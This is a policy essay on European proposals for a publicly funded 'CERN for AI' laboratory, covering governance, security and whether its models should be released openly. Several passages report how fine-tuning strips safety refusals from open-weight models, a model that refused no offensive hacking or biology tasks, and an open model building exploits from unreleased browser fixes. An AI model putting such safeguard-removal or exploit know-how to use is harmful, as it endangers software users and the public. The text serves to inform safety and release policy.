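# CERN-for-AI proposals in Europe and whether their models should be open

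## The first proposals, 2018 to 2023: ELLIS and CAIRNE

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed European research institution for artificial intelligence that several states would fund and run together, as they do with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers began calling for one in 2018, mainly because they feared that Europe was losing its best scientists and its influence over the technology to companies elsewhere. The name now covers plans that differ widely in size and purpose, from a hub for visiting scientists to a €100 billion programme to build alternatives to ChatGPT. On 2 December 2026, seven countries launched a non-profit laboratory of this general kind, the European Future AI Initiative.

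The proposals for a joint AI laboratory funded by European taxpayers differ on whether anyone should be able to download what it builds, and several omit the question. They also differ on how the laboratory should protect sensitive work and on what companies may contribute and take out.

### What "open" can mean

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, documentation and either the training data or a full description of that data, so that outsiders can study how the developer made it. People often call both kinds "open source". The term comes from software, and the OECD's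 *AI openness*, a primer for policymakers, explains why it fits AI poorly.

Open science, the practice of publishing results and methods, is an older and broader idea than open models. A laboratory can publish every paper it writes without releasing any model weights.

A laboratory that withholds a model's weights can release them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies on other people's computers. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, makes this point in *Beyond the binary*, and notes in *Can open-weight models ever be safe* that Hugging Face, a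 website for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards.

### What the proposals borrow from CERN

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), gives each member state one vote in a governing council and requires it to contribute according to its national income. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The members jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Supporters of a CERN for AI see a large computing centre as the modern counterpart of the accelerator.

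Article II of the convention also confines CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from "work for military requirements", and provides that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Article III lets a member state withhold information it already holds if it thinks that sharing it would harm its security, but this exception does not cover what the laboratory itself discovers.

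Supporters of open models can fairly cite Article II as a precedent, but the 1953 text can be read either as requiring an AI laboratory to release its model's weights or as allowing it to keep them. CERN publishes what its physicists measure, and nobody expects it to hand out copies of the accelerator. A trained model is harder to fit under the rule because its weights are both a result of research and the working machine, and unlike an accelerator they are easy to copy. A laboratory could describe its model fully in a paper, let people use it over the internet, and argue that it had made its results "generally available" while keeping the weights. A critic could answer that scientists cannot properly check the model without being able to inspect it.

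The military clause does not help much either, since it restricts CERN's own work but not how others use the results. An AI laboratory could refuse every defence contract, but if it released its weights, any army could use them.

### ELLIS: keeping scientists in Europe

The first appeal came from machine learning researchers, who proposed a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems in an open letter of 24 April 2018, ELLIS (2018). They worried mainly about losing scientists. Europe still had a few top research centres, they wrote, but US companies were continually trying to recruit virtually all of the leading scientists there. The companies offered higher salaries and substantial freedom to do basic research, and every scientist who left was one fewer to teach the next generation.

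The signatories modelled ELLIS's governance on that of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation for the life sciences. ELLIS would also be intergovernmental, with laboratories at the strongest academic sites in its partner countries. Each laboratory might need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years. Researchers from other countries would choose the fellows in each country to prevent national favouritism.

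The letter is most detailed on industry. The signatories wanted basic research "independent of industry interests", but with companies nearby. Researchers could split their time between ELLIS and a university or company laboratory, which would give companies a reason to settle near an ELLIS site. Simple rules on intellectual property would ensure that public money benefited the public. Researchers could start companies based on their own inventions. ELLIS would take a modest share and claim nothing further, as long as the company was formed in a partner country.

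The letter's one rule on publication is that joint research involving industry and public funding "is openly publishable". This gives researchers a right to publish that a corporate partner could not take away, but it does not require anyone to release anything. Part-time fellows could agree exceptions for projects with their home institution if both sides clearly marked off the fields of work.

Two years later, in a position paper of May 2020, ELLIS (2020) used firmer wording, stating that such joint research "should be published openly". Under the paper's sponsorship scheme, a "gold" sponsor paying €100,000 a year would get publicity, preferential access to conferences and a channel for advertising jobs to doctoral students. Companies could also sponsor students directly and negotiate the intellectual property with the university. ELLIS expected these students to publish all their results,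 along with the software that other scientists need to reproduce them. This is the closest the early ELLIS texts come to a rule on releasing models, though it is unclear whether "software" includes the weights.

Neither text mentions weights, which is not surprising years before ChatGPT. The lack of any rules on security is more striking. Some ELLIS groups study the security of AI systems, but the founders did not discuss who might steal the laboratory's work, or what a researcher should do with a result too dangerous to publish. Their choice of EMBL as a model still suggests that they leaned towards openness. EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) describes open science, open access and open data as a long-established culture in Europe's intergovernmental research organisations.

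### CAIRNE: a hub on the scale of Google

On 18 June 2018, a second group of researchers called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), later renamed CAIRNE. The two groups endorsed each other's plans, but ELLIS kept to machine learning, while CAIRNE wanted to cover every branch of AI, including automated reasoning and robotics. Unlike ELLIS, CAIRNE also wanted a central site and took up the name "CERN for AI".

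*A European Vision for AI*, a paper by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, sets out the founders' plan. A network of laboratories would agree on the important research questions and work on them together, as physics laboratories do around CERN. A central hub would have a large computing centre, robotics laboratories and test facilities. In a summary of the plan, CLAIRE described the computing centre as "Google-scale" and put the total budget in the same range as CERN's for at least ten years, with money from the EU, national governments and industry. The hub would have no permanent scientists, so that it did not draw them away from the laboratories it served. Visiting scientists would work there for a time and take what they learned back home.

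Hoos and colleagues named two differences from CERN. AI depends less on a single experimental facility, so the structure could be more distributed. The new body would also work much more closely with industry, to turn results into products quickly. They did not say who would own those results. CLAIRE's *FAQ* partly answers this by stating that the public should own the results of publicly funded research, but a publicly owned model could still be closed.

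The hub would also keep a repository of datasets "open for researchers across Europe", and the network would have secure storage for sensitive data. These two provisions are the closest the 2018 plan comes to rules on publication and security, and both concern data. The repository would be open to a defined group rather than the whole world, an arrangement that a laboratory could in principle use for models too. The founders did consider misuse, and called for a manifesto on the limits of responsible use, in the spirit of the 1955 Russell-Einstein manifesto against nuclear war, that would also cover human-level AI. They did not connect it to the question of what the hub should release.

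By 2023 ChatGPT had changed the argument. In *AI made in Europe*, a statement of 26 June, CLAIRE declared that five years of modest, scattered EU investments had mostly failed and that Europe needed publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. It drew a comparison with the late 1990s, when a publicly funded project and a company, Celera Genomics, were both working to sequence the human genome. The group credited the public project with making the knowledge broadly available to industry as well as researchers, and wanted state-of-the-art AI research and technology to be available "broadly and publicly" too.

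The comparison suggests openness, but the statement does not include a promise to release models, and "available" could mean a download or a public service. CAIRNE also gave AI's growing effect on cybersecurity and military defence as one reason for building up European capabilities. This is in tension with CERN's ban on military work, and CAIRNE did not explain whether its own laboratory would have a similar ban.

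In November 2023 CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of robotics companies and researchers, proposed a "moonshot". It aimed to give Europeans, by the end of the decade, trustworthy alternatives to the generative AI systems built elsewhere. *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated the public cost at roughly €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, or about twelve times CERN's budget each year. A CERN for AI would run the programme from a central hub, which could host carefully curated data, "including sensitive data". Canada, Japan and possibly the United States might join.

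This was a much bigger undertaking than the 2018 hub, and unlike the hub it would produce systems for citizens and companies to use. Whether to release its models therefore mattered far more, but the proposal does not address this. One of its aims was to bring critical technology "under European democratic control". Releasing a model's weights would give up control of the model, though not of the computing centre. The proposal cited as precedents CERN, the European Space Agency and Airbus, a company that sells its products.

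Soon afterwards, Holger Hoos, a founder of CAIRNE, gave his personal view in an interview for Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024). He favoured making any public EU model open source so that others could adapt it and develop new applications. The article also reports that some scientists worried that users could then override the safety measures, and that terrorists might use such a model to make biological weapons. CAIRNE returned to the question in its treaty plan of December 2025.

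### The argument that openness is safer

On 30 June 2023, four days after CAIRNE's statement, ELLIS took a clearer position in *AI Foundation Models* (2023), its roadmap for the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It again asked for an intergovernmental organisation with several sites, now with enough computing power to train the next generation of such models. It argued against concentrating researchers in one place, which it thought would cut them off from the industries and citizens they should serve, and might drive some of the best to leave Europe. The computers used for one training run have to be in the same place because training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, but the researchers can work anywhere.

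On openness, the roadmap goes well beyond the 2018 letter. ELLIS called for open-source practices and gave examples of what they had achieved, including BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers had worked on and that was trained on a French public supercomputer. It acknowledged that transparency could make misuse easier, but judged that the benefits had historically outweighed the risks. It supported this judgment by citing an open letter that its board had "recently co-signed".

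That was LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. LAION is a non-profit that releases models, datasets and code to the public, and its announcement, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), is dated 28 April 2023. ELLIS also lists LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) among the letters it supported, but that one dates from 21 September, after the roadmap. Hoos and Morten Irgens of CAIRNE also signed the April letter, so open models already had support in both camps.

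The signatories wanted to influence the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which was still a draft. They feared that it would treat every foundation model as high-risk and so make open development difficult or impossible. By "open source" they meant the training data, the code and the trained model, which comes close to a fully open model. They argued that if outsiders have all of these, researchers and public authorities can audit the model's performance, develop ways to interpret its inner workings, find risks that the developer missed and prepare countermeasures. With a closed model, they argued, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to show them. The September letter, LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, goes further. It calls open models "inherently safer" and compares them to Linux, the open-source operating system whose large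 community finds and repairs its faults.

The first half of this argument is strong. Independent researchers can run experiments on downloaded weights that no company's online service allows, and they can publish their findings without anyone's permission. The comparison with Linux is weaker. Users can install a repair when someone finds a security hole in Linux, but if a model turns out to help with cyberattacks, attackers can keep using it even after the developer trains a safer version. Outside scrutiny improves the next model and everyone's knowledge of the present one, but it doesn't change the copies already in circulation. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of open-weight models in particular is harder to prevent and trace. The examples in the ELLIS roadmap don't address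 this problem. BLOOM is evidence that public researchers can build a large open model, but it is little guide to how safe it would be to release a far more capable one.

In the April letter, LAION and its supporters asked the EU to build public supercomputers for open-source research, with one qualification. They wanted the highest-risk systems tested there in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, "with robust security controls". They did not specify what should happen to a system that did badly in the test. The Centre for Future Generations later tried to address this with tiered release, under which riskier models face stricter conditions.

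## The Centre for Future Generations' plans, 2024 to 2025: release according to risk

Between 2024 and 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) developed a rule that a public AI laboratory should publish most of its models and limit access to the rest according to how dangerous they are.

### A laboratory for trustworthy AI

CFG's first plan, *CERN for AI*, appeared in 2024, soon after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to pool Europe's AI resources on the model of CERN. In it, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues asked for €30 to 35 billion over three years to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks and that people can safely rely on). They argued that nobody yet knew how to build such systems, and that the leading companies were unlikely to find out because they mostly copied one another. Any deep flaw in the companies' common method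 would therefore affect them all.

The Centre did not think Europe could beat the American companies at that method. The institution would instead run three to ten research programmes side by side, each in a direction that companies had neglected. One might try to build systems mathematically proven to stay within set limits. Another might work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The institution would still train large models of the familiar kind to earn money and gain experience.

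Their estimate came to €31.5 billion, most of it for computing. About 200,000 Nvidia GB200 processors would cost €13 billion, connecting them €5 billion, and buildings and cooling €6.5 billion. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 each per year, would cost €4.5 billion, and energy and other running costs would make up the rest. The processors would be spread over at most five campuses, and the researchers would work at a single hub. ELLIS had warned against concentrating people like this, but Juijn and colleagues thought AI talent was too scarce to divide among several sites.

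The Centre wanted most of the research to be open and the rest to be well guarded. It used a security scale from RAND, an American think tank, that runs from level 1, enough to stop amateurs, to level 5, which might stop the most capable hacking organisations even when they try their hardest. Most projects would need only level 1 or 2, and companies could join them as partners. Models that crossed a risk threshold, along with work on cyber defence, would go into an upper tier at level 3 or 4. In that tier, the institution would store model weights centrally, give few employees access to them and test its staff's integrity from time to time.

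The Centre for Future Generations expected attacks from groups with up to about $10 million to spend, but its immediate priority for guarding model access was level 3 on RAND's scale, which stops groups with about $1 million. Withholding a model's weights works only if they are kept secure, because stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled.

### The "adaptive approach to open source"

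Juijn and colleagues concluded from the evidence available in 2024 that the models of the time were probably safe to leave open, that some later ones might have to be closed, and that the institution could help collect the evidence for that decision. They accepted that open models are easier to inspect, adapt and distribute, but noted that many experts feared serious misuse of the next generation. They relied on a review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, which had found too little evidence either to justify substantial restrictions on open-weight models or to rule out restrictions permanently.

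What the institution built would also depend on what others released. If companies published open models as good as the best closed ones, training similar models from scratch would be wasteful. The institution should build applications on the existing ones, make them safer, and put the rest of its effort into neglected ideas. If evidence emerged that the next generation of models could, for example, help someone design a biological weapon, governments should restrict open releases, and the institution would have to develop its own closed models in the upper tier. The Centre thought the institution could easily begin in the first situation and drift towards a mixture of the two.

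The Centre acknowledged that relying on other developers' open models has a drawback. A public laboratory that built on such a model would depend on the developer's terms, and Meta had already restricted the licence of its Llama 3.1 model in the EU.

The institution would earn money from licences and by charging for online access to closed models. Member countries would share the proceeds, possibly as shareholders, under rules that favoured smaller countries but still rewarded larger ones for investing more. The institution could reinvest the money or use it to lower taxpayers' bills.

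### The blueprint of 2025

The first plan left governance for later. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposed a structure based on ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives its programme directors unusual freedom. In CFG's version, a director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. After that, the director could award grants and choose partners across Europe, and would report directly to the institution's leadership. Each programme would end after five to seven years.

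Universities and companies scattered over many countries can't easily keep secrets, and training a large model takes a team that stays together. The Centre therefore added a second track of in-house teams, often working in secure buildings. These teams would do almost all upper-tier work, with very little outside collaboration. Having two tracks also helps politically, because many countries could host ARPA-style programmes even though only a few could host the central facilities.

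Its weak point is that the leadership would assign a programme to a security tier at the end of the three months, before anyone had trained a model. A model's abilities may only become clear after training. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed a safety and security framework that would apply stricter protection once a system passed a set level of capability, for instance in synthetic biology. That would protect the model from then on, but outside partners would already know how the team had built it.

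CFG recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between public and private funders, instead of CERN's legal form, because negotiating a treaty takes years. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also accept money from companies, admit countries outside the EU and set competitive salaries. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that compared six existing institutions for CFG, found this legal form the best fit.

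Without a treaty like CERN's, the institution would also lack CERN's legal duty to publish, unless its founders wrote one into its rules. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted openness to be a working habit, but did not propose such a duty. They suggested that hiding information without a clear security reason could be grounds for ending a programme.

The founders would be EU countries and their partners in the European Economic Area, together with the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. A country that shared technology without permission could lose its membership.

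Companies could contribute money, staff or data to a programme and receive part of the intellectual property in return. They could also rent spare computing power. They would have an advisory role but no control, and the institution could turn away a company with worrying ties to an untrusted government. At the end of a programme, the institution would usually publish the main results as open source or license them to partners and spin-off companies.

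The blueprint does not specify how large a company's share of the rights could be, or whether a company with a share could stop the institution from publishing a model. ELLIS's 2018 letter, by contrast, guaranteed researchers the right to publish joint work.

### Who decides whether to publish a model

Petropoulos and colleagues described three forms of release. The institution would begin by making its models open source, so that small companies could build on them. If a model was too dangerous for that, "qualified firms" could obtain the weights in exchange for funding a programme. For models that raised extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights and let customers use these models only on its own computers.

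A Member Representative Board would have final approval of "significant" decisions on dissemination. Its members would be politicians' representatives, one from each country, and the European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. A separate Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would advise the representatives and check that the institution followed its safety framework. The executive director would run daily business, which presumably includes minor releases.

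Votes on the main board could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. At CERN, every member state has one vote. Under CFG's proposal, a few large contributors could probably block the release of a powerful model, even if most member states supported it.

The plan also gives the institution an awkward incentive, because the more dangerous it judges a model to be, the more money it can make from it. An open model brings in no licence fees, a licensed model helps fund research, and a model that the institution hosts itself could, according to the plan, earn more than its programmes need. Independent experts provide some protection, but they only advise, and the governments that make the final decision would share in the income.

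### Tiered release

In *Beyond the binary*, published in July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations turned to AI developers in general. It proposed that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that it can control the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. There are no numbered tiers or numerical thresholds in the proposal, but it does describe four kinds of access:

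- Anyone can download the weights. CFG expected this to remain appropriate for most models.
- Only credentialed researchers can download them, after a check on who they are and how they will protect the weights. This is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have a clear scientific benefit. CFG compared it to the way the UK Biobank, a large medical database, gives approved researchers access to its data.
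- Researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox but never receive the weights.
- Nobody outside gets access, because no form of release is safe enough.

CFG wanted national AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. It did not list separately the evidence needed for each kind of access. Developers would test a model against specific threats, for example by checking whether it helps someone attack a power grid. They could present the results as a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about the model's safety to the evidence for it. The UK's institute already worked with this format.

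CFG's blueprint would give restricted weights to companies that pay, while *Beyond the binary* would give them to researchers who pass a check. A public laboratory could serve both groups, but every additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and a single leak has the same effect as open release.

### One model, two outcomes

Suppose one of the institution's in-house teams trains a general-purpose model to help public offices summarise files and write software. Anyone who downloads the model could remove its refusals, so the testers should remove them before its release. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. The Centre for Future Generations describes how the company trained the model to carry out malicious tasks and then measured how well it did.

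If the altered model would not really help a hacker or a would-be bomb maker, the team writes up its safety case, the expert board reviews it, and the political board approves the release. The institution then puts the weights online, so a start-up can adapt the model to Estonian legal documents without asking anyone, and a university can study how it works internally.

Now suppose the same tests show that the model is very capable at hacking and can find unknown flaws in common software and write programs that exploit them. CFG's rule would not allow an open download. The model could still be very useful to people who defend computer systems, so vetted security researchers might receive the weights while others work with it in a sandbox. Under the blueprint, a cybersecurity company could pay for a copy instead. If the boards considered the danger extreme, the institution would keep the weights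 and only host the model, or not release it in any form.

CFG did not say where it drew the line between "too dangerous to open" and "extreme", so two careful boards could treat the same model differently. The decision would not have to be permanent, because CFG wanted developers to ask whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions", and those conditions change as defenders fix their software and other developers publish their own models.

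### Does withholding help when rivals publish?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) bases its case for caution on two premises, that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove a model's safeguards. Both hold up well. CFG notes that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, and standard tests often miss the change. Some developers release models with few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

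CFG also discussed methods for making safeguards harder to remove, including some that try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. It supported more research on these methods but considered them too immature to rely on.

The two premises show that releasing a model is a serious step. They do not show that waiting prevents harm, which would also require that attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere.

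Critics have a good reply to this. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business, argued that freely available models had made such restrictions pointless. If that is right, a European laboratory that kept a similar model to itself would deprive European companies and researchers of it without stopping criminals.

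The strength of the reply depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In *Beyond the binary*, CFG cited a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. It is now much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the real gap longer.

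The gap has not shrunk steadily, however. The research group Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). The gap is also wider in hacking, the ability that matters in the example above. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed like the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers slightly older models and gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

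So if the institution's model were as good at hacking as the best closed ones, withholding the weights would gain defenders roughly half a year. That is worth having if they use the time to find and repair flaws with the model's help, but users also have to install the repairs. In an experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Half a year may achieve less against biological misuse. CFG wanted stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and governments seldom introduce such controls in six months.

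Withholding the institution's model would achieve almost nothing if it were no better than what anyone can already download. This could well be the usual case in the early years. CFG did not expect the institution to work at the frontier from the start, and the blueprint starts with open release.

A sensible rule would therefore compare each model with the best open-weight model already available. OpenAI made such a comparison for gpt-oss and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. The Centre for Future Generations objected that this standard shifts with each release. Every developer can cite the last release to justify going slightly further, and after enough small steps everyone has access to a model that no one would have published in a single step. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to developers that go beyond what is already public.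 A laboratory that only matches existing open models adds little danger.

CFG proposed a common standard for all developers but acknowledged that this was far off, noting that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Until such developers accept the same rules, a European institution can decide only whether it will be the first to openly release a model with a dangerous ability, and only if its models are more capable than the open ones.

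## CAIRNE's treaty plan and the case for open public models, 2025

CAIRNE had used the name "CERN for AI" loosely since 2018. In a December 2025 report, it modelled its proposal on CERN's legal and financial structure. Hoos and Irgens, the network's chair and deputy chair, argued for the proposal in an article for the news service Science|Business. The article draws on the December report, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from CESAER, an association of technical universities.

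### A laboratory founded by treaty

CAIRNE identified six features that it believes made CERN successful. Governments founded the laboratory by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and secures its funding for decades. All of its money is public, and no company, country or single organisation (such as the European Commission) controls it directly. Each member state appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. CERN concentrates people and equipment in one place, and scientists from all over Europe work there for a time before taking their experience home.

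Hoos and Irgens doubt that any model would suit AI better than CERN's. They want a coalition of EU countries and like-minded states to found such a centre, since in their view the Commission's schemes bear little resemblance to CERN. They name no budget, site or number of staff. In January 2024 Hoos had told Science|Business that a public AI model would cost "small billions" of euros, including salaries and computers. He also said that a joint undertaking, the legal form that CFG later recommended, might run the project. A treaty takes longer to agree than a joint undertaking, but under one a government can't easily drop the project in its next budget.

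The plan also changes what companies would contribute. In 2018 CAIRNE's founders expected industry to supply part of the money and wanted closer ties with it than CERN has. With only public funding, the laboratory would have no corporate partner with a claim to its results. Companies would benefit mainly because some of the visiting scientists would come from them and later return. In 2023 Hoos and Irgens wanted the benefits of the research to be accessible "broadly across industry and society", but they did not specify in either article who would own a model or on what terms a company could use it.

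CAIRNE's six features do not mention model weights. They also leave out two of CERN's best-known rules, the duty to publish and the ban on military work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) says that CERN insists on open access for all its research, and that its distance from military research helped it become a global centre. A treaty copied from the 1953 convention would include both rules, but founders who wanted only CERN's structure could leave them out. For now, the best clue to what CAIRNE's leaders would do with a model is Hoos's personal view from 2024 that it should be open source.

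If the founders wanted a rule on releasing models, the treaty might be the wrong place for it. Treaties are hard to amend. That suits a duty to publish papers, but a promise to release every model would bind the laboratory long after its models could do things the founders had not foreseen. The treaty could instead state a general principle and let the governing body decide whether to release each model. Scientists would then take part in the decision, whereas in CFG's plan the independent experts only advise the governments' representatives.

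Hoos and Irgens do not discuss security either. A single site would make weights easier to guard, but a steady flow of visitors to and from laboratories and companies across Europe would make methods hard to keep secret. CAIRNE counts this flow among CERN's strengths, and it is a strength for open research. CFG, by contrast, wanted permanent in-house teams for its most sensitive work.

### Two other designs

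CERN itself has supported a less centralised design than CAIRNE's, which is modelled on CERN. In June 2025, CERN, EMBL, the European Southern Observatory and the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble, jointly answered a Commission consultation on AI in science. They proposed an AI Research Council to set the direction and a small number of Centres of Excellence, some inside existing research organisations. The four had an interest in this arrangement because they could host the centres themselves.

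The four organisations wanted the results of the research to be "broadly shared and disseminated", and offered to help distribute computing time fairly among scientists. For industry, they proposed a continuing exchange of problems and solutions, and training to help researchers move into companies. The paper does not cover weights, corporate funding or intellectual property. The organisations' long experience of open science is mostly with papers and data, where researchers seldom have to ask whether a result is too dangerous to share.

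A year earlier, *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) had proposed merging three existing ideas into one large programme: a "CERN for AI in Science" from the Commission's scientific advisers, CAIRNE's moonshot, and a Sovereign Tech Fund for Europe's digital public infrastructure. Renda is director of research at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The three ideas have different implications for openness and industry. A science facility mainly serves researchers, while the moonshot was to produce systems for the public and for companies. A fund for digital infrastructure would probably favour open code, like Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for the upkeep of widely used open-source software. The abstract justifies the merger on grounds of competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and sets no terms for releasing models or for companies.

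### Why taxpayers might want the weights

The fullest argument that a public model should be open comes from outside these plans, in *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Tarkowski and Sieker called for a family of "permanently open-source, democratically governed models" that companies, public bodies and communities would all build on. Users would be free to run, study, change and pass on the models, so the developers would have to publish the code, the design and the weights. The developers would also use open datasets "wherever possible" and document where all the data came from. The family would include a large general model and smaller ones for particular languages, sciences or devices.

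Tarkowski and Sieker give several reasons for this, some of which also support a hosted service, where people use the model over the internet while the laboratory keeps the weights.

One argument for open models is that the public should benefit from what it pays for. A CEPS commentary (2024) put the average long-term return on publicly funded research at 20% a year and urged the Commission to fund a European language model. That figure covers research in general and doesn't favour open models over hosted ones. A laboratory could give every school and company in Europe cheap access to a model without releasing it, and could even earn money, as CFG proposed. But releasing the weights has a practical advantage, because people who download a model pay for their own computing, while the owner of a popular hosted service has to pay for as long as people use it.

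The brief's main concern is independence from foreign suppliers. Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, and 83% of it goes to American providers. A public service on European computers would reduce this dependence whether or not its weights were public. But a ministry that relied on the service would still have a single supplier, which could change the model or lose its funding. With its own copy, the ministry could keep the version it trusts and process confidential files on its own machines. OpenEuroLLM (2025), an EU-funded project, similarly argues that open models let countries and companies adapt them and stay in control. The laboratory could also meet the ministry's needs by giving copies to public bodies under contract, so independence is a good reason to share weights with some users, but not necessarily with everyone.

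Strong Chinese models that anyone in Europe can already download also complicate the independence argument. But their developers could stop publishing new versions, and most developers of open-weight models disclose little about their training data. A European public model would be worth having even if it were somewhat weaker, because Europe could keep updating it and document its training data.

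Scientific research is the strongest argument for full release. The owner of an online service can alter the model at any time, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a year later may be testing a different model. Researchers usually need the weights to find out why a model behaves as it does, and they also need the data and code to find out how training produced that behaviour. CFG's vetted access would work for an approved team, but other scientists could check the team's findings only if they were approved too.

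Whether a small company needs open weights depends on its business. Many would prefer a hosted service, because running a large model requires expensive chips. A company that wants to rework the model thoroughly, or use it in a factory with no internet connection, needs the weights and a licence that permits its use. The Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge allowed its four winners to release their models for non-commercial use only, which is little help to companies that want to sell products built on them.

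Open Future's *A Public Option for AI Development* adds that supporting start-ups is not enough to reduce dependence on large technology companies, because those companies buy many of the start-ups. A buyer can withdraw a start-up's product but not a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A hosted service cannot offer this permanence. CFG treats it as the main danger of releasing weights, while Tarkowski and Sieker see it as a guarantee that no later government, board or buyer can take the model away from the public that paid for it.

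The guarantee of permanent openness would cover dangerous models too. Tarkowski and Sieker treat AI as a "normal technology" with gradual effects, and concentrate on economic dependence rather than catastrophic misuse. They want European public models to stay at or near the frontier, but propose no safety test that a model must pass before release. Their brief appeared in January 2026, three months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. A public laboratory that built a model as capable as Mythos would have to choose between the guarantee and CFG's tiered release.

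As with CAIRNE's moonshot, open release would limit "democratic control" to the choice of which models to build and what data to use.

### OpenEuroLLM: openness at a small scale

Europe already has a publicly funded project that tries to publish everything. OpenEuroLLM began in early 2025 and is to run for three years. It has a budget of €37.4 million and 20 partners, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The partners include companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn. The project aims to build a series of language models for all the official EU languages and several others.

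OpenEuroLLM's website, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, defines "truly open" as including data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. The project also promises to share intermediate results and involve outside developers. The ELLIS Institute, one of the partners, also lists weights. Together, these are close to a fully open model and much more than most companies publish when they call a model open.

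OpenEuroLLM's largest documented release so far came in July 2025, when it and a partner project, HPLT, announced 38 models, each for one language and with 2.15 billion weights (OpenEuroLLM, *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2*, 2025). The teams trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also published copies of each model saved every 1,000 training steps, so that researchers can trace when it acquired a particular ability.

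These are very small models by current standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which gives about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations for each of the 38 models. Tarkowski and Sieker set the threshold for a large model at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 8,000 times more than each of these models took.

The project has since put much of its effort into data. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported that MixtureVitae, a dataset it built with LAION and others from permissively licensed material, matched or outperformed strong datasets with less permissive terms. It also worked with another European project, EuroLLM, on a large multilingual set of computer-generated training text, because most European languages have too little natural text to train on.

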